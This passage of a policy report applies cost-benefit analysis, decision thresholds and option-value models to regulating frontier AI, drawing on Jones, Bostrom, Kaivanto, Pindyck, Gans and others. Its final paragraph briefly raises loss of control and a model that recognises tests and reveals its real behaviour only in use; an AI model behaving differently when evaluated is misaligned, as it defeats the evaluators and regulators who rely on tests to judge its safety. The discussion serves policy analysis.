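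| How fast extra income loses its value (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite income at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare. When it is 2 or more, welfare approaches a ceiling, and even infinite income adds little to a comfortable life. This ceiling does not limit the benefits of medical progress. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and a longer life directly offsets a risk of losing one's life.

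The level of risk matters just as much. In a simpler version of Jones's model, society chooses how many years to run the AI and faces a new risk of extinction each year. When γ is 1 and the yearly risk is 1 percent, the best choice is to run it for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction overall. At 2 percent, the best choice is never to start. Jones says he made up both risk figures to show the tradeoff. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, which many people would reject.

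In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much protection from it is worth. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per head. His baseline assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years and that spending could eliminate at most half of it. Spending a full year's output would remove half of that reducible portion. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of national output every year for the decade, without counting any benefit to future generations.

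This answer depends heavily on how well the spending works and how large the starting risk is. If money could eliminate only a fifth of the risk, the figure would drop to 5.9 percent. If the starting risk were 0.1 percent and everything else stayed the same, the figure would be zero. By the same reasoning, a safety rule that lowered the risk of everyone dying by one in 100,000 would be worth $100 per person, or about $34 billion for 340 million Americans. Anyone who uses this figure has to show that the rule would lower the risk by that much.

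For the cost of delay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts years of life instead of income. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and supposes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would lead to medicine that stops ageing. People now have about 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Where x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once raises life expectancy if

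**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent.

This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same formula would give a limit of 33 percent. The formula also leaves out future generations and how the extra years are distributed. A policy certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would pass the test, because the average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, but hardly anyone would accept it. A higher life expectancy is therefore not enough to make a risk acceptable.

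Bostrom also considers richer models in which safety research lowers the risk over time. In these models, waiting is often worthwhile, but usually for less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and research is slow. In many cases, the best strategy he finds is to develop the technology quickly and pause briefly before full deployment, because researchers learn most once they have the actual system. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

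Most frontier rules would delay far less than Bostrom's models assume. A 90-day hold on one AI model delays a cure by 90 days only if the cure depends on that model and no other model can do the work in the meantime. Laboratory work and clinical trials may also take so long that the hold makes no difference. An estimate that attributes 170,000 deaths a day to a licensing rule ignores these conditions.

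### How large the worst loss can be

The expected loss from rare disasters may come mostly from events that nobody has ever seen. Suppose a $1 billion disaster has a 1-in-100 chance, and larger disasters come in steps, each ten times as costly as the one before. The expected loss then depends on how quickly the probability falls from one step to the next.

| Each step up is | Expected loss, counting disasters up to $1 trillion | Expected loss, counting disasters up to $100 quadrillion |
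|---|---|---|
| 100 times less likely | $11 million | $11 million |
| 10 times less likely | $40 million | $90 million |
| 5 times less likely | $150 million | $5.1 billion |

The larger limit is a little more than the value of every human life at $10 million each. The limit hardly affects the total in the first row, but in the last row every step adds more than the one before, so the total depends mostly on the limit chosen. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. Researchers can seldom tell from data which row is right, because the rows differ most for events too rare to observe.

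The economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate change could have this structure. There is little evidence about extreme warming, so its probability may fall slowly as warming gets more severe, while the loss of welfare grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. The expected loss can then be infinite, and a cost-benefit analysis would recommend giving up almost anything to reduce the risk slightly. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this holds only under special assumptions. If the worst possible loss is finite, or if the probabilities fall fast enough, the expected loss is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works.

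Nordhaus's reply makes the calculation possible, but the answer is still imprecise because the finite figure in the last row of the table depends largely on the chosen limit. Both of Jones's papers avoid infinite losses by giving each lost life a finite value, so the loss from extinction is only the sum of those values.

Philosophers call an extreme version of the problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger demands money and threatens a harm so vast that, however unlikely it is, a victim who multiplies the harm by its probability will conclude that they should pay. In *Rules for Robots*, a Competitive Enterprise Institute paper, Broughel urges AI regulators to recognise that they face tradeoffs and to avoid this trap. The warning is right when the only support for a harm's probability is that nobody can prove it to be zero.

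It is weaker against the probabilities that AI researchers give. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. He compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent and led Americans to give up nearly 4 percent of a year's output.

Survey answers, however, are opinions, not counts of past events. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments must be able to justify such forecasts to the people whom the resulting policies would burden, for instance when they restrict open models. This is a fair demand to make of a regulator who quotes 5 percent as if it were a measurement. Treating the probability as zero also requires justification.

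A practical answer is to cap the loss and publish the cap. One natural cap is the value of the lives and property of people alive now. Longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions, can imply that governments should reduce existential risk even if that requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley give a reason for the narrower cap: they think democratic governments cannot act on that implication, but that standard cost-benefit analysis already makes the case for preventing catastrophes.

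Leaving out future people is itself an ethical choice. When Jones adds future people equal in number to the present population, the optimal level of spending he estimates rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of output. A regulator can report results with and without future people to show how much that choice matters.

### Ranges and sensitivity tests

Regulators can often defend a range for an input even when they can't defend a single figure. A sensitivity test varies one input at a time across its range to see whether the decision changes. In a hypothetical case, restricting a model costs $100 million in lost benefits. Without the restriction, there is a 0.1 percent chance of a $400 billion disaster, or $400 million in expected harm. The restriction would halve that harm, saving $200 million on average, for an expected net gain of $100 million.

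| Input | Range | Net gain at the low end | Net gain at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the restriction | $50 million to $150 million | $150 million | $50 million |
| Share of harm prevented | 30% to 80% | $20 million | $220 million |
| Probability of disaster | 0.01% to 1% | −$80 million | $1.9 billion |
| Size of disaster | $10 billion to $10 trillion | −$95 million | $4.9 billion |

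Neither the cost of the restriction nor the share of harm it prevents changes the decision here on its own. The regulator would learn more from better evidence on the probability and size of the disaster than from another survey of business costs. But changing one input at a time can miss bad combinations. If the restriction costs $150 million and prevents only 30 percent of the harm, it loses $30 million on average.

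To account for combinations of his uncertain inputs, Jones draws them all at random 10 million times. The best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of output, but it is zero in a third of the draws, mostly because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. These results also depend on the ranges Jones chose for the inputs. When he widens the range for extinction risk from 0 to 2 percent to 0 to 10 percent, the average rises to 20.7 percent of output.

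When even a range would be guesswork, *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, recommends comparing the worst outcome of releasing a model with the worst outcome of not releasing it, including the benefits people would forgo. It acknowledges that the result will be a judgement. The comparison is useful only if both outcomes are plausible, because otherwise anyone could change the result by imagining a bigger disaster.

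## Setting the probability of danger at which to act

Once a regulator has roughly estimated the losses from wrongful intervention and wrongful inaction, it can calculate how likely danger must be to justify a restriction. For a possible catastrophe, that probability can be 1 percent or less, so the regulator may be right to restrict a model that is probably safe.

### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C1 the loss from a wrongful intervention and C2 the loss from wrongful inaction. Restricting the model is a mistake only if it is safe, so the expected loss from restricting it is (1 − p) × C1. Allowing the model is a mistake only if it is dangerous, so the expected loss from allowing it is p × C2. Restriction is better when p × C2 is larger than (1 − p) × C1, which is the same as

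**p > C1 / (C1 + C2)**

If both errors do equal harm, the regulator should act when danger is more likely than not. If wrongful inaction does 99 times as much harm as wrongful intervention, the regulator should act when the probability of danger reaches 1 percent.

Doctors use this rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces it to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing B with C2 and H with C1 gives the formula above.

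B is the improvement from treatment, which may be much less than the harm the disease does. C2 likewise covers only the harm that the restriction would prevent. Suppose that holding a model back costs $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. If holding it back would certainly prevent the catastrophe, the threshold is about 1 percent. If it would work only half the time, because another developer may release a similar model, the threshold is about 2 percent. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes a related correction for misuse, separating the harm people would do without AI from the harm that AI adds.

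Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same harm in both the probability and the loss. This mistake is easy to make with AI because "dangerous" may describe what a model can do or what will happen after its release. Suppose one in ten models that could help somebody make a biological weapon would lead to a catastrophe if released. If p is the probability that a model has the ability, C2 is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, but if p is the probability that releasing the model leads to a catastrophe, C2 is the full loss. A regulator who applies the one-in-ten reduction to both p and C2 will underestimate the expected harm by a factor of ten.

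Each threshold applies to one restriction and is not a general level of acceptable risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A hold that costs $20 billion would be justified to prevent a $1 billion loss only if the probability of danger were above 95 percent, but a filter that costs $10 million would be justified at about 1 percent. A regulator that decides against a hold may therefore still have good reason to require a cheaper restriction.

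Other industries usually start from a fixed limit on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the yearly probability regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few calculated them from costs and benefits. Some are especially strict about large accidents. In the Dutch nuclear industry, an accident that kills 100 times as many people must be 10,000 times less likely, whereas the formula would lower the threshold by a factor of only about 100. An AI regulator who wants this extra caution can raise C2 by more than the number of deaths alone would justify, but should say so.

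### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a wrongful hold costs $20 billion, a missed catastrophe costs $2 trillion, and 1 percent of models would cause a catastrophe if released. The threshold for holding a model is a 0.99 percent probability of danger (20 / 2,020). A test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones.

Out of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 safe models. Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms are correct, so an alarm raises the probability of danger from 1 percent to 8.3 percent. This is far above the threshold, so the regulator should hold the model. After a clean result, the probability falls to 0.11 percent, and the regulator should release the model.

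The test is worth acting on even though eleven of every twelve alarms are false, because the eleven wrongful holds cost $220 billion in total and the one correct hold prevents a loss of $2 trillion.

The table compares three policies by their expected error cost per model, with the lowest in bold.

| Case | Threshold | Probability after an alarm | Never hold | Always hold | Hold on alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
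| Base case | 0.99% | 8.3% | $20 billion | $19.8 billion | **$3.98 billion** |
| Catastrophe costs $200 billion | 9.1% | 8.3% | **$2 billion** | $19.8 billion | $2.18 billion |
| Base rate is 0.1% | 0.99% | 0.89% | **$2 billion** | $19.98 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Both of these changes | 9.1% | 0.89% | **$0.2 billion** | $19.98 billion | $2.02 billion |
| Catastrophe costs $20 trillion | 0.10% | 8.3% | $200 billion | **$19.8 billion** | $21.98 billion |

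In the base case, the test saves $15.8 billion per model compared with holding every model. If the loss or the base rate is ten times smaller, an alarm falls just short of justifying a hold. The regulator should then release the model whatever the result, so the test is useless for this decision. An alarm could still justify a cheaper safeguard.

If the catastrophe is ten times larger, the test is again useless, this time because the regulator should hold every model whatever the result. The test misses one dangerous model in ten, so a clean result still leaves a 0.11 percent probability of danger, which is slightly above the new threshold.

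### How strong the evidence must be

The likelihood ratio of a test result is how many times more often dangerous models produce it than safe ones do. In the example, it is 90/10 = 9 for an alarm and 10/90 = 1/9 for a clean result. If p is the base rate, the regulator should hold a model when

**likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × C1/C2**

The right-hand side is the critical ratio. In the base case it is 99 × 0.01 = 0.99, which lies between the ratios for a clean result and an alarm, so whether to act depends on the test result. The critical ratio rises to 9.9 if the loss is ten times smaller, and to 9.99 if the base rate is ten times smaller. In either case, an alarm's ratio of 9 is slightly too low to justify acting.

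A regulator can often use this rule without precise inputs. Holding on an alarm is the best policy whenever the critical ratio is between 1/9 and 9. That range covers base rates from 0.11 to 8.3 percent if the losses are those in the example, and catastrophes that cost between $220 billion and about $18 trillion if the base rate is the example's. Two people whose estimates of one input differ by a factor of 50 may therefore still agree on the policy.

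However, the test in the example is very good. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares it with a benchmark (a fixed set of prompts) on which an unsafe model responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. A run of about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses would be as informative as one clean result from the example's test. A clean run on 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, has a likelihood ratio of only 0.77.

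That would often be too little to justify release. If the base rate in the example were 2 percent, the regulator would need a ratio below 0.49. By Kaur's formula, this would take a clean run on about 1,400 prompts, or about 140,000 if harmful responses were 100 times rarer.

A high detection rate is not enough either. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that draws harmful output from 90 percent of dangerous models but also from 85 percent of safe ones. In the base case, such a test would save less than $1 billion per model compared with holding every model.

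### Where to put the cut-off on a score

Many tests produce a score instead of an alarm. The regulator then has to find the score at which the likelihood ratio equals the critical ratio. Kaivanto does this with signal detection theory, a standard method for separating signals from noise. If the scores of safe and dangerous models follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, the best cut-off is

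**midpoint between the averages + (standard deviation² / gap between the averages) × ln(critical ratio)**

The scoring example from the start of this report had averages of 50 and 60 points, a standard deviation of 10, a base rate of 10 percent and losses of $100 million and $2 billion. The critical ratio is 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, and its natural logarithm is −0.8. The best cut-off is therefore 55 − 10 × 0.8 = 47, where the expected error cost is $75 million, slightly less than the $77 million at a cut-off of 50.

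A lower base rate or a more costly restriction raises the cut-off, and a larger catastrophe lowers it. A better test makes the cut-off less sensitive to all three. If dangerous models average 70 points, the best cut-off is 56 and the expected cost falls to $41 million. If the catastrophe were then judged to be ten times smaller, the cut-off would rise by only about 12 points, compared with 23 under the weaker test.

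### Precaution and innovation as two ends of one rule

Kaivanto uses this model to reconcile two principles that people usually treat as rivals. Under the weak precautionary principle, best known from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under the innovation principle, which a European industry group has promoted since 2013, lawmakers should assess how rules affect innovation. In Kaivanto's weak version of the innovation principle, a regulator may let an innovation proceed without full certainty if its benefits outweigh its costs.

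When wrongful inaction is harmful enough compared with wrongful intervention, the best cut-off is so low that practically every model scores above it. The regulator should then restrict without waiting for better evidence, in line with the weak precautionary principle. If wrongful intervention is sufficiently more harmful, the regulator should let the model through, in line with the weak innovation principle, because practically every model scores below the cut-off. The regulator chooses how rare exceptions must be for "practically every" to apply. In Kaivanto's illustration, a test score has at most about a 0.3 percent chance of leading to the opposite decision.

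The wait-and-monitor range lies between the two ends, and there the regulator decides by the score. The base case of the worked example is in this range, because the regulator releases some models and holds others. Kaivanto stresses that a credible risk of serious damage does not automatically justify leaving this range. The probability, the cost of the restriction and the quality of the evidence also matter.

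If safe and dangerous models get the same scores, the middle range disappears. Every result has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the regulator should restrict all models if the critical ratio is below 1 and none if it is above 1. The critical ratio in the worked example is 0.99, so the regulator should hold every model. Raising the estimated cost of a hold from $20 billion to $20.3 billion would put the ratio just above 1, and the regulator should then release every model.

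Kaivanto thinks this could explain why AI policy becomes polarised when people distrust the science. They have only their own estimates of the costs and the base rate, and even small differences in those estimates can lead them to opposite extremes. Their disagreement may matter less than the lack of a useful test. In this example, both policies cost about $20 billion per model, and a useful test would have saved about $16 billion.

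### Values that people refuse to trade

Stronger versions of both principles rule out such a calculation. In the 1998 Wingspread Statement, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists called for precaution even when cause and effect have not been established, and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, without mentioning costs. A still stricter version would ban a risky activity until scientists show that it will do no damage. On the other side, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues that speculative concerns should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI.

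Kaivanto connects the strong versions with protected values, which people refuse to trade for any amount of anything else. In the formula, losing such a value counts as an infinite loss. If C2 is infinite, the threshold is zero, and any possibility of danger justifies a restriction. If C1 is infinite, the threshold is 100 percent, and only certainty of danger does. No test can rule danger out completely or prove it beyond all doubt, so evidence makes no difference in either case.

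Strong precaution also has trouble with restrictions that are themselves dangerous, such as a hold that delays a vaccine. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein argues that there are risks on all sides, so a regulator who tried to guard against all of them could neither act nor refrain from acting.

Refusing to trade a protected value against other benefits may still be reasonable. A legislature might decide that no benefit justifies knowingly giving the public working instructions for a weapon of mass destruction, and forbid it. But a regulator would still have to decide how sure it must be that a particular model provides such instructions, which is a question about the legal standard of proof.

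### When the probability is unknown

Nobody has a reliable base rate for catastrophic models. Koessler and colleagues note that there is little data from past incidents, that experts poorly understand why AI systems fail, and that companies and governments each hold only part of the relevant information. The test's error rates are also hard to establish, because nobody can try it on a large set of models known to be catastrophically dangerous. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform release decisions but not determine them. They also warn that a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

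Overestimating the base rate can be about as expensive as underestimating it. *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the problem of a regulator who greatly overestimates the probability or severity of a catastrophe and delays AI as a result. In the worked example, the base rate is 1 percent. A regulator who believed it was 10 percent would hold every model, at an extra cost of $15.8 billion per model. One who believed it was 0.1 percent would hold none, at an extra cost of $16 billion per model.

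A range for the base rate may be enough to choose a policy. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for cases where people know only the limits of a probability. If the base rate in the example is between 0.5 and 5 percent, the regulator should hold after an alarm wherever the true rate lies in that range. A range of 0.01 to 50 percent is too wide for the regulator to choose a policy from the calculation.

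Some economists deny that a probability can ever be wholly unknown. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, discusses Milton Friedman's argument that people act as if they had assigned a probability to every event. By that argument, the regulator in the example who releases an untested model is acting as if the danger were below 1 percent. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also make choices from which somebody could infer probabilities, yet they still face real uncertainty. The implied figure is useful because a regulator who cannot defend it should reconsider the decision, but it is not evidence of how dangerous the model is.

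### Maximin and other rules without probabilities

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes how decision theory handles a choice without known probabilities. The first step is to discard any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. If a filter would protect people as well as a hold in every case and impose a smaller burden, the regulator can drop the hold. No single method is best for choosing among the remaining options.

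The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the worked example, the worst outcome is a $2 trillion loss for a release and a $20 billion loss for a hold, so under this rule the regulator should hold every model, even if only one in a billion is dangerous.

Another rule, minimax regret, compares each option with what would have been best in hindsight and picks the one whose worst possible shortfall is smallest. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a paper on the economics of climate change, calls maximin often too conservative and minimax regret less so. In an example of Sunstein's, a new technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, compared with a ban. A regulator following maximin would ban it to avoid the small loss, while one following minimax regret would allow it because a mistaken ban would forgo $2 billion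 a year.

The two rules agree, however, when a catastrophe is possible. In the worked example, the largest regret is $2 trillion from releasing a model and $20 billion from holding it. Treating danger and safety as equally likely also leads to a hold, since 50 percent is far above the threshold. Under all three rules, the regulator would hold back any model for which someone can imagine a disaster that costs more than the hold.

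*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends Robust Decision Making, a method that looks for policies that work tolerably well under many different assumptions. In the worked example, holding on an alarm is a good candidate because it is the best policy across a wide range of base rates. Someone still has to decide which assumptions are plausible enough to include.

In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the rule generally terrible for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he accepts it in some circumstances. He builds on the philosophers John Rawls and Stephen Gardiner, who think maximin makes sense when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains given up, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Phillips-Robins objects that regulators need probabilities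 to decide which threats are realistic, and could then use those probabilities in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Sunstein worries instead that these conditions make the rule almost trivial. Anyone would remove a possible catastrophe if they had to give up practically nothing to do so, but removing the worst risks of AI would also remove very large benefits. A society that spent whatever it took on each conceivable catastrophe might have nothing left for more likely dangers. He therefore reserves maximin mainly for cases of real uncertainty in which one option's worst outcome is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule does not cause extremely large losses.

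Delaying the publication of one model's weights by a few months might meet these conditions if the model could plausibly help someone make a biological weapon and customers could use a hosted version in the meantime. An indefinite ban on all frontier models would not, because it would give up far too much. If the ban also left people without a defence against a natural pandemic, its worst outcome might be mass death too, and maximin would no longer clearly favour it.

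## Choosing between acting now and waiting for evidence

The threshold formula compares restricting a model now with never restricting it. A regulator can often also wait for better evidence before deciding. Waiting is worthwhile if the evidence is likely enough to change the decision and little harm will happen in the meantime. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, first for forests and pollution and more recently for AI. Their conclusions depend on what people can undo and how they learn.

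### Option value

Suppose a government is deciding whether to clear a forest for farming. Farming would bring in $10 million during the first few years and $100 million afterwards. The forest is worth either $160 million or $20 million, with equal probability, depending on what biologists find in it. Clearing it now is worth $110 million, and preserving it forever is worth $90 million on average, so clearing is the better of those two options. The government could also wait those few years while the biologists finish, then clear the forest only if they find little. It would then get $160 million half the time and $100 million the other half, or $130 million on average.

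The extra $20 million is the option value of leaving the forest alone. The idea comes from two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk.

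The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* points out that waiting has option value only if further study can resolve the ignorance. It also describes research on Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered considerably less than ordinary disputes about what the forests were worth.

A regulator waiting for evidence about an AI model can hold the model back while researchers study it, or leave it available and postpone the restriction. If the developer wants to publish the model's weights, only holding it back lets the regulator choose later between allowing and restricting it, because published weights can't be recalled. If the developer can switch the model off, leaving it available also preserves that choice, provided no disaster happens first.

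### Pindyck's two irreversibilities

Pindyck (1998) points out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that a policy can be irreversible, as can the harm it is meant to prevent. A power company that has installed equipment to clean its smoke cannot get its money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. This sunk cost is a reason to postpone the rule, but pollution may stay in the air for decades, which is a reason to act early. An analysis that counts only one of these irreversibilities will be biased.

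In Pindyck's model, a pollutant accumulates, the harm per ton fluctuates unpredictably, and the government chooses when to commit to ending emissions. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should act once the expected harm avoided exceeds the cost. Pindyck finds that it should wait until the expected harm avoided is β / (β − 1) times the cost, where β is greater than 1 and falls as uncertainty grows. With an interest rate of 4 percent and no trend in the harm per ton, this multiple is 1.4 if the harm per ton typically fluctuates by 10 percent a year, 2 at 20 percent, and 3.7 at 40 percent.

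In this model, more uncertainty always means more delay, because adopting the policy commits society to all its future costs, while waiting another month adds only a month's pollution. Pindyck admits that it may be extreme to treat every cost of the policy as sunk. Sims, an economist who followed up this work, counts political inflexibility along with sunk costs and reports that together they often matter more than irreversible damage to the environment.

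The result applies poorly to an AI catastrophe because the entire loss could occur during the month of waiting. The costs of restricting AI are also only partly sunk. A developer cannot recover what it spent on a new filter, and a legislature may find a licensing agency hard to abolish, but a temporary hold stops costing money soon after it ends. Pindyck's argument is therefore a better reason to take time over a permanent licensing system than to avoid a short hold.

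### Learning does not always justify more precaution

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) show that expecting scientists to know more soon does not necessarily mean society should be more careful until then. In their model, people consume something that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on how much they consume over two periods. Scientists learn more about the toxicity between the periods.

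The prospect of better science affects current consumption in two opposing ways. Society will be able to adjust its later consumption to the findings, so it has less need to make sacrifices now. But that adjustment also makes later consumption more variable, which leads people who prepare for an uncertain future to consume less now. Gollier and colleagues find that the second effect is larger only if prudence, the strength of the motive to save against future risks, is more than twice risk aversion.

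In the most common model of preferences, this condition requires γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value, to be below 1. Jones's work on extinction uses the same γ, with values of 1 or more in its examples. At exactly 1, better information would not change the level of precaution in the first period, and above 1 it would justify less precaution.

Irreversibility changes these results somewhat. In a numerical example with a γ of 0.5, better information cuts first-period consumption from 10 units to 4 if society can remove what has accumulated, and to less than 2 if it cannot. With a γ of 2, better information raises consumption if the accumulation is reversible, but can raise or lower it if the accumulation is irreversible. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so regulators cannot get a general answer from the theory. A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect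 Revisited*, argues that irreversibility favours caution more widely than economists had recognised, though it finds exceptions.

Gollier and colleagues' model suits harms that build up with use, such as those from carbon dioxide or asbestos, because people can partly make up for early overuse by cutting back later. Cutting back later would not make up for an engineered epidemic. Even so, expecting to know more next year is not enough reason to restrict an AI model or to leave it alone, because the choice depends on how much the new knowledge would save and what could go wrong before it arrives.

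### A two-period example

In this illustrative example, a model has a 5 percent probability of being dangerous. Intervention costs $20 billion and would prevent a $2 trillion catastrophe. If the regulator had to make a final decision now, it should intervene, because 5 percent is well above the threshold of about 1 percent. But it could also leave the model available for a year while researchers study it. There is a 60 percent chance that they settle whether the model is dangerous. If they don't, the regulator intervenes at the end of the year.

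Waiting saves money only if the model is safe and the researchers establish this, which avoids the $20 billion intervention. The expected saving is

**0.95 × 0.6 × $20 billion = $11.4 billion**

The expected loss from the danger is 5 percent of $2 trillion, or $100 billion. If a share s of that danger falls within the year, waiting costs s × $100 billion. Waiting is therefore better only if s is less than 11.4 percent. If a dangerous model were equally likely to cause a catastrophe in any of the next ten years, s would be 10 percent and waiting would be slightly better. If the danger were spread evenly over five years, s would be 20 percent and the regulator should intervene now.

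The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Waiting pays if the share of danger in that year is below |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4% |
| 20% chance of settling the question | 3.8% |
| 1% probability of danger | 59% |
| 20% probability of danger | 2.4% |
| Catastrophe costs $20 trillion | 1.1% |
| Regulator can lift the restriction after a year, having spent only $2 billion | 2% |

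The last row shows why sunk costs matter. If the regulator can lift a restriction as soon as researchers clear the model, restricting the model during the study costs only $2 billion more than waiting, so waiting has a much smaller advantage. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so waiting in that case means accepting the whole danger rather than only the first year's share.

The example also assumes that the researchers are never wrong. Suppose that when they do reach an answer, they mistakenly clear one dangerous model in 20. This adds an expected loss of about $3 billion, and waiting is then the better choice only if less than about 8.7 percent of the danger occurs in the first year.

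A regulator that plans to intervene after an inconclusive year may end up waiting indefinitely. If the next year offers the same chance of an answer at the same risk, the calculation will again favour waiting. This is reasonable as long as the risk and the prospects for research stay the same. But either may get worse, for instance because more people learn to misuse the model or researchers have already run their best tests, so the regulator should estimate both again each year instead of renewing the wait automatically.

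### Opposite advice about the speed of AI adoption

Two economic models of AI lead to different conclusions about whether learning is a reason to slow down. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have already adopted it cannot switch back.

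The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it becomes that there will ever be one. Acemoglu and Lensman start from a 20 percent probability and assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8 percent. They also assume that the harm in an affected sector is one to five times its output and that half the sectors that adopt the new technology cannot switch back to the old one. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly, starting with the sectors where the harm would be smallest, and to reach full adoption after about 40 years.

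If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent a year instead of 2.6, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption in the model because the technology's potential harm grows along with its abilities, and a short delay takes little away from benefits that lie mostly in the future. The result reverses for sectors where the harm would be smaller than the benefits.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by assuming that people discover harms only by using the technology. Suppose an AI system brings benefits of $1 billion a year and has a 30 percent chance of also causing $4 billion of damage a year. A year's use loses $200 million on average. But if everyone uses the system for a year, society learns whether it is harmful, and can stop if it is or gain another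 $1 billion in the second year if it isn't. The second year is therefore worth $700 million on average, which more than makes up for the first year's expected loss. If society could not stop, the two years would lose $400 million on average.

Gans compares these cases with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover harms without public use. The table shows how the chance to learn should affect early adoption. An optimist here is someone who already expects the benefits to exceed the harm on average.

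| Source of knowledge | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | Faster | Slower for optimists; faster for some pessimists |
| Laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists; no change for pessimists |

Acemoglu and Lensman's paper belongs in the bottom right of the table because its model assumes that society learns as time passes, however few sectors use the technology. They argue that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses before adoption is widespread. In their conclusion, however, they concede that early use might teach something, in which case trying the technology in a few sectors could make sense. The two papers therefore disagree more about facts, which may differ from one harm to another, than about economics.

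In Gans's model, a technology is reversible if society can stop using it, even if society cannot repair the damage already done. This distinction matters little when a year's damage is modest. But with a benefit of $20 billion a year and a possible loss of $2 trillion, the chance to learn through use raises the highest acceptable probability of danger only from 1 percent to about 2 percent. Gans is mainly concerned with lesser harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and his argument is much stronger for those.

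A coding assistant that introduces errors fits Gans's assumptions well. Its customers notice faults that no laboratory would find, and they can stop using it. Help with biological weapons is closer to the case Acemoglu and Lensman describe, since researchers can test for it under controlled conditions and waiting for evidence from real use could mean an epidemic. Loss of control is harder to place because a model that recognises tests may reveal its real behaviour only in use, but the first serious failure could be irreversible. This suggests allowing limited use under close observation.

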